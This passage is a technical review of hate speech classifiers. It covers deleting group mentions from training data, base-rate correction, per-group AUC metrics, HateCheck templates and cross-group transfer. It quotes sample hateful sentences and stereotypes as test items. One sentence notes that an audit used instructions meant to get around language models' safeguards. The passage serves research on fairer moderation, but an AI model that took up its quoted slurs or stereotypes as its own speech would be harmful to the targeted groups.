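In the small model, deletion does no harm if b and d really are zero, meaning that hostile words predict abuse of this group as well as they predict abuse in general. The same insults and threats are often used against different groups, so the classifier can learn them from comments about anyone, but stereotypes are less often shared between groups. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) found that hate speech differs considerably with its target, so the loss of accuracy probably depends on the group.

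The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural test because it produced a kind of anti-Asian abuse that older datasets could not contain. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, on two general abuse datasets collected before the pandemic. They then tested it on two sets of pandemic tweets. In one set, 85% of the abuse was explicit, compared with only 8% in the part of the other set that they labelled for explicitness.

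| Training data | F1, mostly explicit abuse | F1, mostly implicit abuse | AUC, mostly explicit | AUC, mostly implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Founta tweets | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The F1 scores exaggerate the difference because F1 tends to be lower when abuse is rarer, and 43% of the tweets in the mostly explicit set were abusive, compared with 19% in the mostly implicit set. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, shows a smaller gap in the same direction. A classifier trained on tweets from the mostly implicit set reached an AUC of 0.94 on test tweets from the same set, so the task was learnable.

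The Wikipedia-trained classifier missed tweets such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus", but could identify them after the researchers added 3,000 pandemic tweets to its training data. This supports the argument when abuse is implicit, but suggests the argument applies less when abuse is explicit. The older data lacked both this kind of abuse and any discussion of the pandemic, including its vocabulary, so the experiment can't show how much missing mentions of a group would matter on their own.

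Pretraining is a more serious objection. A language model may have read thousands of articles about antisemitism before anyone fine-tunes it, in which case b and d start from useful values instead of zero. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models both with only a prompt and after fine-tuning on 67,452 machine-written texts about 34 groups. The scores are average F1 on four hate speech datasets.

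| Model | Parameters | Prompt only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 9.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 34.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 47.9 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 70.7 | 78.4 |

The labelled texts added 58 points for the smallest model and 8 for the largest. A prompted Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters reached 81.1, higher than any of the fine-tuned models. The smallest models may have struggled partly with following the instructions rather than with recognising hate, so the table probably overstates how much they learned about the groups. Still, labelled examples seem to matter much less for a large model. Losing the examples about a single group should matter even less, since examples about the other 33 groups would remain.

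Larger models also handle quotation better. Gligorić and colleagues tested systems on hateful statements and on expert-written replies countering them. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, given only a prompt, wrongly flagged 9% of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful statements.

These results come from prompting, which leaves a model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights. If the distortion that Kumar and colleagues found in image models also occurs in text models, fine-tuning on data that never mentions the group could erase some of the knowledge from pretraining. The success of prompted models therefore doesn't show how well a classifier would perform if a developer fine-tuned it after deleting the examples that mention the group.

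Pretraining also has gaps. Zhang and colleagues tested prompted models on six kinds of hate that had emerged recently, and GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 85.5 on anti-Asian hate but only 39.0 on hate related to face masks. Part of that difference may come from the study's definition of hate speech as attacks based on inherent characteristics. Wearing a mask isn't one, so a model could apply the definition correctly and still score badly.

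The gap is clearer for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had labelled the posts as reclaimed or derogatory. No system reliably matched their labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Labelled examples might not fix this either, because the meaning of such a post often depends on who wrote it, which the text alone may not reveal.

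## Base rates, thresholds and the loss that overall accuracy hides

Deleting every mention of a group also changes how common abuse is in the training data. In the invented set of 20,000 comments, 30% of the 1,000 that mention the group are abusive. Suppose that 8% of the other 19,000 are abusive. The full set then contains 1,820 abusive comments, a base rate of 9.1%. Deleting the mentions lowers the base rate by only about one point, to 8%, but it also removes the classifier's only evidence that comments mentioning the group are abusive nearly four times as often as other comments.

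In real comment sections, toxicity can be more common among comments that refer to particular identity groups. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) published 1.8 million forum comments with toxicity labels from human raters. About 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that raters marked as referring to homosexual people, 21% for transgender people and 14% for women.

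### Correcting a score for a different base rate

A classifier's score depends on the base rate in its training data as well as on the text. If a developer knows the base rate where the classifier will run, Bayes' rule gives the adjustment:

corrected log-odds = log-odds of the score + ln[π₁ / (1 − π₁)] − ln[π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the base rate in the training data and π₁ the base rate among the new texts. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) writes the same rule as a multiplication of odds, which is easier to do by hand.

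Suppose the model trained after deletion gives a comment about the group a score of 0.25, which means the odds of abuse are 0.33, or 1 to 3. Correcting the base rate from 8% (odds of 0.087) to 30% (odds of 0.429) multiplies those odds by about 4.9. The corrected odds are 1.64, a probability of 0.62, so the comment is probably abusive.

The correction has the same effect as lowering the threshold for comments that mention the group. A site that flags comments scoring above 0.5 would have to flag these comments when their uncorrected score is above 0.17. For a site with a threshold of 0.7, the lower threshold would be 0.32.

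The right threshold for corrected scores depends on the cost of each kind of error. If letting an abusive comment through is three times as bad as hiding a harmless one, a site should flag everything with at least a 25% chance of being abusive. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about a quarter of the texts with a score of 0.25 are abusive. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar point out in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) that modern neural networks don't meet this condition, so a developer has to recalibrate the scores before correcting them.

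Often nobody knows the new base rate. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker estimate it from unlabelled texts. Their procedure corrects every score using a guessed base rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. They tested it on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test cases, the network's accuracy was 90.1% without correction, 93.6% with the estimated base rate and 94.0% with the true one. The estimated base rate was 14.7%, somewhat above the true 10%.

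### Why the correction can't replace the deleted comments

The correction assumes label shift, meaning that only the base rate differs between the two sets. Among abusive texts, and likewise among harmless ones, the same words must appear at the same rates in both sets. Saerens and colleagues explain that this holds if a developer chooses training examples by their labels alone. Example deletion violates this condition because it selects comments by what they mention.

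In the invented example, hostile words are much weaker evidence of abuse in comments about the group than in other comments. Among comments that don't mention the group, hostile words are about 100 times as common in abusive ones as in harmless ones. Among comments about the group, they are only three times as common (60% against 20%), because so many harmless comments quote or report abuse. The correction does not change this difference.

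| Comments about the group | Score after deletion | Score after correction | True share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hostile words | 90% | 98% | 56% |
| Without hostile words | 1% | 5% | 18% |

The correction moves the score further from the truth for comments with hostile words. It moves the score in the right direction for the others, but not nearly far enough. At a threshold of 0.5, no decision changes, and the classifier still gets 740 of the 1,000 mentions right.

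Knowing the base rate more accurately wouldn't help. The procedure of Saerens and colleagues would estimate the base rate among these mentions at about 36%, fairly close to the true 30%, but largely by luck, because the harmless comments that look abusive roughly offset the abusive ones that look harmless.

A base-rate correction adds the same amount to the log-odds of every mention, so it can't change how they rank. If the classifier scores "Jews are born greedy" below a reply that quotes the sentence to reject it, it will still do so after the correction. To reverse that order, the classifier would have to learn something about the stereotype, from labelled examples or from pretraining.

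So the correction is useful when the classifier's main problem after deletion is a wrong base rate for the group, which is most likely if people attack the group with the same insults they use against everyone else. A developer can check this with a few hundred labelled mentions of the group. If the corrected scores match the observed shares of abuse at both high and low scores, the base rate was the problem. If they are too high in one range and too low in another, the classifier probably lacks knowledge of the content.

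### Precision when abuse is rare

Developers can make the opposite mistake by training or testing on data in which abuse is much more common than in ordinary conversation. Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate however common abuse is. Its precision still depends heavily on the base rate, as these counts for 10,000 texts show.

| Base rate | Abusive texts | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
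|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |
| 8% | 800 | 640 | 460 | 58% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.7% | 70 | 56 | 497 | 10% |

If a developer tested the classifier on a set of texts about a group, 30% of them abusive, about seven of every eight flags would be correct. On a forum where only 2% of the texts about the group are abusive, three of every four flags would be wrong. To people who discuss the group there, the classifier would seem to flag texts just for naming the group, even though it lets 95% of harmless texts through.

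The scores would also be too high. If the classifier learned from mentions that were 30% abusive, a score of 0.9 calibrated on those mentions would correspond to a probability of only 0.30 on the forum. This matters when replacing deleted comments about the group with new ones. If the new comments came from a site where people mostly attack the group, the classifier would learn what the abuse looks like, but it would also learn a base rate that is wrong almost everywhere else.

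The bottom row of the table uses a measured base rate. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from those posted on September 21, 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

They tested Perspective, two prompted language models and a range of public hate speech classifiers on these tweets. They measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. The mean score was 9.4% on the random tweets, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck.

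Part of this gap comes from the difference in base rates. A classifier that assigned scores at random would have an average precision equal to the proportion of hateful text, which is about 0.7% for the tweets and 69% for the English version of HateCheck. Relative to these baselines, the 9.4% on the tweets is better than it looks, and the 87.2% on HateCheck is less impressive.

The classifiers also made real mistakes. Insults and swearing that didn't attack a protected group made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Some neutral tweets, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman, scored highly because they quoted hate speech. The best classifier did not get both precision and recall above 50% in any of the languages or countries.

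### What overall accuracy leaves out

In the invented example, 5% of the comments mention the group. A classifier that flags hostile words correctly classifies 98.3% of the other comments, and we assume that deletion doesn't change this. On the comments that mention the group, accuracy is about 90% with mixed training data and 74% after deletion. Overall accuracy therefore falls by 0.8 points (5% of 16), from 97.9% to 97.1%.

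Chance variation in training can also produce differences this small, so Dixon and colleagues trained each version of their classifier ten times. A developer who trained each version once could easily dismiss the drop as noise.

Overall recall is more sensitive, falling from 88% to 84%, because the mentions contain 16% of all the abuse. The overall AUC falls from about 0.93 to 0.91, if the classifier trained on mixed mentions also gives only two different scores. A reader can't tell from either figure that the classifier now misses 40% of the abuse of this group, or that it wrongly flags a fifth of the harmless comments about it.

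The loss can disappear from measured accuracy if the developer deletes comments that mention the group before splitting the data into training and test sets. Accuracy then rises from 97.9% to 98.3%, but only because the test set no longer contains those comments, which are the hardest to classify. Flores and colleagues warn against comparing accuracy on samples with different base rates, and here the content of the samples differs as well.

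### Measuring one group at a time

The simplest remedy is to calculate recall and the false positive rate separately for each group. After deletion, the classifier in the example catches 88% of the abuse in comments that don't mention the group, but 60% in comments that do. It wrongly flags 0.9% of the harmless comments that don't mention the group and 20% of those that do.

Dixon and colleagues condense such figures into a single number for each kind of error. For every identity term, they take the absolute difference between the term's false positive rate and the overall rate, then add up the differences:

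false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(term)|

Dixon and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the false positive rate for each identity term and the overall rate, and do the same for false negatives. A sum of zero means that the classifier makes that type of error equally often for every term. A classifier that flagged everything would also score zero, so the sums don't show whether a classifier is accurate. They also depend on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates are equal on their general test set, and a site with a different threshold could see a different pattern.

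Borkan and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by using three versions of the AUC. They call texts about a given identity group the subgroup and all other texts the background.

- Subgroup AUC is the probability that an abusive text about the group scores higher than a harmless text about the same group. A low value means that the classifier can't tell the two apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) is the probability that an abusive background text scores higher than a harmless text about the group. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
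- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) is the probability that an abusive text about the group scores higher than a harmless background text. A low value warns of missed abuse.

All three compare one abusive text with one harmless text, so they don't depend on how many of each the test set contains. This makes them suitable for comparing groups with different base rates. An earlier measure by Dixon and colleagues, the pinned AUC, mixed a sample of the group's texts with a sample of all texts and was sensitive to differences in base rates.

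In the invented example, the three AUCs, with ties counted as half, distinguish a wrong base rate from missing knowledge. For the last column, we again assume that the classifier trained on mixed mentions gives only two different scores.

| Measure | After deletion | After deletion and base-rate correction | Trained on mixed mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
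| BNSP AUC | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The correction raises the score of every comment that mentions the group. Abusive ones now almost always rank above harmless background comments, but many harmless ones also now rank above abusive background comments. The subgroup AUC stays at 0.70, well below the 0.89 that the classifier could have reached with the deleted comments.

The opposite pattern appears when a classifier ranks a group's texts correctly against each other but scores them all too high. On simple template sentences containing the word "homosexual", an early version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It ranked abusive sentences with the word above harmless ones almost every time, but more often than not it also ranked harmless sentences with the word above abusive sentences without it.

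A smaller shift can leave all three AUCs close to 1. To detect it, Borkan and colleagues define the average equality gap, which compares texts with the same label. For abusive texts, it is one half minus the probability that a background text scores higher than a text about the group. The gap is zero if neither tends to score higher, and 0.5 if the group's texts always score higher. In one of their simulated cases, all three AUCs were at least 0.99 while the gap was 0.42. A single threshold could still have separated abusive from harmless texts perfectly there, so a large gap doesn't always mean the classifier makes more errors.

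None of these measures replaces a check at the threshold a site uses. An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and Flores and colleagues argue that it therefore describes an ideally calibrated version of the model. A classifier could have an excellent subgroup AUC and still flag nothing about the group if every score falls below a threshold of 0.7.

Measuring a classifier's performance on one group also requires enough texts about that group. If the developer sets aside a tenth of the 20,000 comments for testing, the test set will contain about 100 comments that mention the group, 30 of them abusive. A measured recall of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. That is narrow enough to detect the fall from 85% in this example, but a loss of 10 or 15 points could be mistaken for chance. Rare groups need extra test examples, even if the developer leaves text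 about them out of the training data.

### Template tests such as HateCheck

Researchers can produce those extra examples by writing sentences with a blank and filling it with the names of different groups. Dixon and colleagues made 77,000 sentences this way, half of them toxic. *HateCheck* is smaller but covers many more kinds of expression. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed it by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate.

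The suite contains 3,728 sentences in 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, including threats, slurs, implicit insults and ones with deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" alongside "I hate immigrants", or sentences that quote hate speech to denounce it. Five annotators checked each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and every other sentence from the same template.

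Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial tools, SiftNinja and Perspective's score for attacks on identity. They also fine-tuned BERT separately on the Davidson and Founta tweets. The table gives the share of sentences each classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | All hateful | All harmless | Neutral statements about a group | Denunciations that quote hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Davidson tweets | 76% | 36% | 21% | 27% |
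| BERT, Founta tweets | 66% | 48% | 59% | 33% |
| Perspective | 90% | 48% | 84% | 16% |
| SiftNinja | 9% | 87% | 100% | 80% |

SiftNinja's perfect result on neutral statements doesn't show that it is accurate, because the tool flagged hardly anything. It caught only 8% of blunt statements such as "I hate" followed by a group's name. A developer who deletes identity mentions from training data to stop false positives, and then tests only sentences like "I am a gay man", could likewise mistake a classifier that misses most hateful statements for an accurate one.

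The two BERT models had almost identical overall scores but very different accuracy on text about particular groups. On test tweets from their own datasets, their F1 scores, averaged over the hateful and non-hateful classes, were 70.8 and 70.3. On HateCheck templates about disabled people, the model trained on the Davidson tweets was right 71% of the time and the other model 37%. On the same templates about women, the figures were 35% and 52%. The models had the same architecture, so Röttger and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Nobody had deleted any group from either dataset, so the result doesn't measure the effect of deletion.

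HateCheck would probably understate that effect. Its templates have to make sense for all seven groups, which rules out most stereotypes about any one of them. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the suite lacks hate specific to particular groups, such as misogynistic tropes. Yet these are the expressions a classifier is least likely to learn from comments about other groups. A model that had learned only to recognise hostile words would do well on "I hate [group]" and "I live with two [group]", and would fail mainly on the denunciations and on implicit insults such as "[group] belong in a zoo".

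The sentences are also short, averaging about nine words, and have no surrounding conversation. Borkan and colleagues found more bias in real comments than in template sentences, although the groups with the worst results were broadly the same in both. Röttger and colleagues say that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a particular weakness is absent, and they recommend using HateCheck alongside real test data.

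*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the HateCheck test suite to ten languages but leaves out tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. A classifier that wrongly flags reclaimed slurs could therefore pass every test in those languages.

### Two audits from 2026

Template tests are most informative when they compare the same sentence across groups. In their audit of four language models, Wang and Song calculated each group's excess error by subtracting the average error rate for the other six groups on the same HateCheck templates from its own error rate. They also counted how many of the 325 hateful templates got different verdicts depending on the group named.

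| Model | Balanced accuracy, full suite | Hateful templates with differing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% |

MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy but was the most consistent model. It often flagged people who quoted hate speech to challenge it, whichever group they were defending. Hy4 was slightly more accurate overall, but its verdict depended on the group in about 34 of the 325 hateful templates. Comparing the models by balanced accuracy would not reveal this difference.

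Hy4's miss rate was also 2.9 percentage points higher for hate against immigrants than for hate against the other groups. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, the gap grew to 6.7 points. The definition lists national origin but not immigration status, and the model's explanations for several of the new errors mentioned that omission. A definition that omits a group can therefore make a classifier miss more hate against that group, even if the training data stays the same.

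Adjusting a threshold wouldn't solve the problem in these models. Wang and Song prompted each model to rate its confidence in its answers, and found no consistent difference between groups in the ratings for wrong answers. MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors.

Separate error rates for each group can be misleading if the test texts about one group are harder than those about another. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of all harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups, accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 errors on harmless sentences about Black people.

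Wang and Song tested only four models, all from Chinese providers, on English sentences, so other models might do better or worse. The audit also doesn't show why the gaps exist, because the models' training data aren't public.

The second audit used longer, machine-written texts. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated Shen and colleagues' 2025 study of how well hate speech detectors handle text from language models. They asked nine models to say something positive, neutral or negative about each of 34 groups, sometimes adding instructions designed to get around the models' safeguards. After removing refusals, they tested the detectors on the remaining 10,953 new texts and the original study's texts. For each detector, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1.

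Perspective had a precision of 77% and a recall of 87% on the original texts. Becker and colleagues report that its precision was only 15% on texts about gay people, where it correctly flagged 87 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight". All but one of the other detectors had a similar problem with this group.

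These counts need caution. They add up to 595 flagged texts, but the new dataset has only 314 texts about gay people, and the original study's design allowed for at most 324 per group. The 595 must therefore include repeated texts, texts about other groups or some other mistake.

Becker and colleagues attribute the problem to their thresholds because it doesn't appear in the original study's results. That explanation fits poorly with their own comparison. Most of their thresholds were close to the original ones, and one of the two that changed most belonged to BERT-HateXplain, the only detector without the problem. A real bias against the word "gay" is possible, given Perspective's history, but an error in matching texts to groups would also explain why so many detectors failed at once.

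Labeling errors can also introduce group differences. Becker and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, label their new texts. When they checked it against the human labels in the original dataset, its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians but only 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people. Its most common error was to label harmless texts as hateful. If a detector correctly let such a text through, the audit would count it as missed hate, and this would happen more often for some groups than for others.

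## How well classifiers detect abuse of groups missing from their training data

The most direct way to measure the effect of example deletion is to delete every comment about a group, retrain the classifier and test it on comments about that group. At least two studies have come close to this, both using Civil Comments, a dataset of reader comments from news sites that Borkan and colleagues published. Researchers have more often trained classifiers on abuse of some groups and tested them on abuse of others.

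### Two deletion experiments

Bikkanur and Zorian fine-tuned BERT on two training sets of equal size. One mixed all kinds of comments, and the other excluded comments that raters had marked as referring to an identity group. The classifier trained without these comments had a slightly higher overall AUC, 0.973 against 0.970, but it did worse within most groups. Each cell in the table gives the AUC with the mixed set first and with the identity-free set second.

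| Comments about | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC (low values warn of false positives) | BNSP AUC (low values warn of missed abuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 0.86 → 0.82 | 0.87 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.93 |
| Black people | 0.87 → 0.84 | 0.85 → 0.91 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Muslims | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.94 |
| Jews | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.96 → 0.94 |
| Christians | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.94 |

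Deletion mainly lowered the scores of comments about Muslims and Jews. Both harmless and abusive comments about them ranked lower relative to other comments, but the classifier separated the two kinds as well as before, so a lower threshold for these comments could recover the missed abuse. For comments about gay and Black people, the classifier became worse at separating abusive comments from harmless ones, which no change of threshold can fix.

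Bikkanur and Zorian attribute the lower scores of the classifier trained on the identity-free set to the base rate of toxic comments. They report 13 harmless comments for every toxic one in that set and 5 in the mixed set. But the second ratio applies only to the mixed set's comments about groups. By their own counts, 8.0% of the whole mixed set was toxic, compared with 7.1% of the identity-free set. A more likely cause is that 16% of the mixed set's comments about groups were toxic, and the classifier trained without such comments could not learn this.

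The deletion was also incomplete. Raters had checked only about 405,000 of the 1.8 million comments for identity, and about 235,000 of those mention no group. Bikkanur and Zorian state a training set size of 360,975, and their detailed counts add up to a far larger number. The identity-free set must therefore include unchecked comments, some of which probably name a group, so the experiment may understate the loss. They also report no repeat runs, so a difference as small as the 0.01 for Christians could be due to chance.

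Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, used only comments that raters had checked. They started with 100,000 comments, removed those that mentioned a religion and fine-tuned BERT on the rest. The classifier had an F1 of 0.57 on test comments about religion and 0.65 on the other test comments.

Much of that gap probably existed before the deletion. A classifier trained on all 100,000 comments scored 0.60 on comments about Christians, 0.59 on those about Muslims and 0.62 on those about Jews. Deletion therefore seems to have lowered the scores by about 3 points. For comparison, more than tripling the training data raised the overall F1 by 1.5 points.

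Schäfer and colleagues then tried to make the classifier depend less on the particular groups in its training data. They added a second classifier that predicts, from the network's internal features, which of 24 identities a comment mentions. They then trained the network to make this prediction harder:

change to the network = −η × (gradient of toxicity loss − λ × gradient of identity loss)

Here η is the size of each training step, and λ sets how strongly the network unlearns identity. With λ at 0.1, F1 on comments about religion rose from 0.57 to 0.59, while F1 on other comments fell from 0.65 to 0.64. In another version, the network unlearned whether a comment mentions any group. F1 on religion stayed at 0.57 and F1 on other comments fell to 0.58, so this more general information seems useful. Schäfer and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are uncertain.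 On nine other datasets, the correction produced no gain on average.

### Training on one group and testing on another

In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built separate datasets of hate against ten groups. They drew equal numbers of hateful texts from each of four collections: Civil Comments, HateXplain, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and a set of YouTube, Twitter and Reddit comments. This prevents a classifier from doing badly on a new group merely because the texts come from a different site. Hateful texts made up 30% of the data. The harmless texts in each dataset were labeled with either that dataset's group or no group, so the training data for one group contained very little that annotators had marked as being about the other nine.

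The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 60% of each of the ten datasets and tested each copy on the remaining 40% of all ten. They trained each classifier five times and averaged the results. The table shows F1 for hateful texts, in percent, for five of the groups.

| Trained on hate against | Black people | Jews | Muslims and Arabs | LGBTQ+ people | Women |
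|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 78 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 29 |
| Jews | 21 | 80 | 26 | 18 | 14 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 39 | 57 | 77 | 28 | 30 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 22 | 20 | 15 | 72 | 29 |
| Women | 49 | 45 | 42 | 57 | 70 |

Across the ten groups, classifiers average an F1 of 69 on the group they were trained on and 32 on the others. Only 10 of the 90 cross-group scores are higher than 46, the F1 from flagging every text. The classifiers' main problem is that they miss hateful texts. A classifier with an F1 of 32 catches at most about a third of them, provided its flags are at least as precise as random ones.

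Transfer between two groups can be much better in one direction than in the other. Training on hate against Muslims and Arabs gave an F1 of 57 on hate against Jews, but the reverse gave only 26. The amount of data may explain part of this, since the first training set had 13,712 texts and the second 5,080. The largest set, on women, also transferred best, with an average F1 of 46 on the other groups. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the 1,832 texts about men gave an average of 33 on other groups, while the 10,544 about LGBTQ+ people gave 21.

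The kind of identity mattered a good deal. The researchers combined the groups into three categories and repeated the test.

| Trained on hate about | Race or ethnicity | Religion | Gender or sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 77 | 74 | 42 |
| Religion | 56 | 79 | 30 |
| Gender or sexuality | 48 | 48 | 71 |

Classifiers trained on hate about race detected hate about religion almost as well as classifiers trained on hate about religion did. The two categories overlap because people often attack Jews as an ethnic group and treat Muslims and Arabs as the same. Some texts counted in both categories, which probably raises the score. Classifiers trained on either category did not detect hate about gender or sexuality well.

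The targeted group's social power mattered less. A classifier trained on hate against marginalized groups had an F1 of 73 on such hate and 61 on hate against dominant groups, such as white people, men and Christians. A classifier trained on hate against dominant groups had an F1 of 58 on that same kind of hate, but it had only about a twentieth as much training data.

Some theorists argue that hate against dominant groups is a different phenomenon because it lacks a history of oppression. If so, including it in training data might confuse a classifier. Researchers tested this on seven datasets by replacing such texts with other hateful ones, keeping the dataset size and the proportion of hateful texts the same. Performance improved significantly on two datasets. As a control, they removed hate against other groups that were about equally common. Performance again improved on two datasets,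 but it fell on one, so removing hate against dominant groups in particular had no consistent benefit. The removed texts were also missing from the test data, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a classifier detects hate against a group missing from its training data.

These experiments can't separate the effect of losing abusive mentions from the effect of losing neutral ones, because the cross-group test withheld both and the removal test withheld only hateful texts. The cross-group test is also harsher than ordinary deletion of training examples, since a developer who deletes texts about one group can still train on abuse of all the others. To measure the effect of neutral mentions, researchers would need to train one classifier with no texts about a group and another with only the neutral texts restored, then compare both with a classifier trained on everything.

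### What carries over between groups

The Carnegie Mellon researchers also looked for the words that best distinguish hate against each group. Most are names for the group, including many slurs. Others refer to a stereotype, a history of persecution or a current dispute. These include "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, "oven" and "gas" for Jews, "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people, and "BLM" (Black Lives Matter) for Black people. The word "oven" is harmless in nearly every other comment, so a classifier can't learn from hate against other groups that it may refer to the Holocaust.

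*On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) includes two tweets that illustrate the difference between abuse that could target any group and abuse specific to one. "Muslims bungle everything they attempt" would be an insult whichever group it named, so a classifier could learn the pattern from abuse of other groups. "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms" makes sense only about women, and a reader has to know the stereotype that women exaggerate their complaints.

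Classifiers should more easily detect threats and general insults against groups missing from their training data, because people use these against many targets. The tests on pandemic tweets fit this. But shared wording isn't always enough, as the missed threats in recombined posts showed. In an example from Calabrese and colleagues, a classifier may learn to recognise comparisons to parasites only when they are about immigrants, because people make that comparison more often about immigrants than about women.

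Classifiers also miss abuse of groups that are surely present in their training data. Hy4, one of the current models that Wang and Song prompted, missed "Women are just so sickening" but flagged the same sentence about each of the other six groups. Of the 32 hateful sentences about women that it missed, eight were plain expressions of dislike or disgust and nine contained altered spellings. Recognising most of these requires no special knowledge of misogyny.

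### New groups or new sources

Testing a classifier on a new group often means using a new source of text too, and the change of source can lower performance more than the change of group. Parent and colleagues trained three older kinds of classifier, none built on a pretrained language model, on tweets about gay people, Jews, Muslims and women. In every tweet the group was the subject of a negative verb, as in the two examples above. They tested the classifiers on a second, more varied set of tweets, and separated its hateful tweets about the same groups from those about other groups. The table shows F1 in percent, averaged over the hateful and non-hateful classes.

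| Classifier | Original tweets | New tweets, same groups | New tweets, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74 | 58 | 52 |
| Random forest | 71 | 52 | 51 |
| Naive Bayes | 74 | 65 | 57 |

For the first two classifiers, most of the drop came from the new source. For naive Bayes, the new source and the new groups each accounted for about 8 points of the drop. When Parent and colleagues added a fifth of the new tweets to the training data, F1 on the rest rose to between 65 and 71. The added tweets covered both the new groups and the new style of writing, so we can't tell from this gain which mattered more.

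Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, tested whether a classifier trained on general abuse can detect abuse of women. The general data came from BAN-PL, a collection of posts from the Polish site Wykop, including some that moderators had removed. The misogyny data was 867 Facebook comments about a controversy involving the influencer Anna Lewandowska. Gajewska fine-tuned two Polish language models and measured F1 averaged over both classes.

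| Trained on | Tested on | Polish BERT | HerBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| General abuse | General abuse | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| General abuse | Misogyny | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Misogyny | Misogyny | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The last row shows that these models could learn the task. Many of the comments contain no familiar insult. One warns that a peasant woman can leave the cowshed but the cowshed will never leave her. Of the two models trained on general abuse, Polish BERT tended to miss misogyny and HerBERT tended to flag neutral comments.

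Two safety classifiers trained on several kinds of harmful text, but not on the misogyny data, did better. HerBERT-Guard scored 0.69 and Bielik-Guard 0.63. Broader training may therefore make up for some, but not all, of the missing data.

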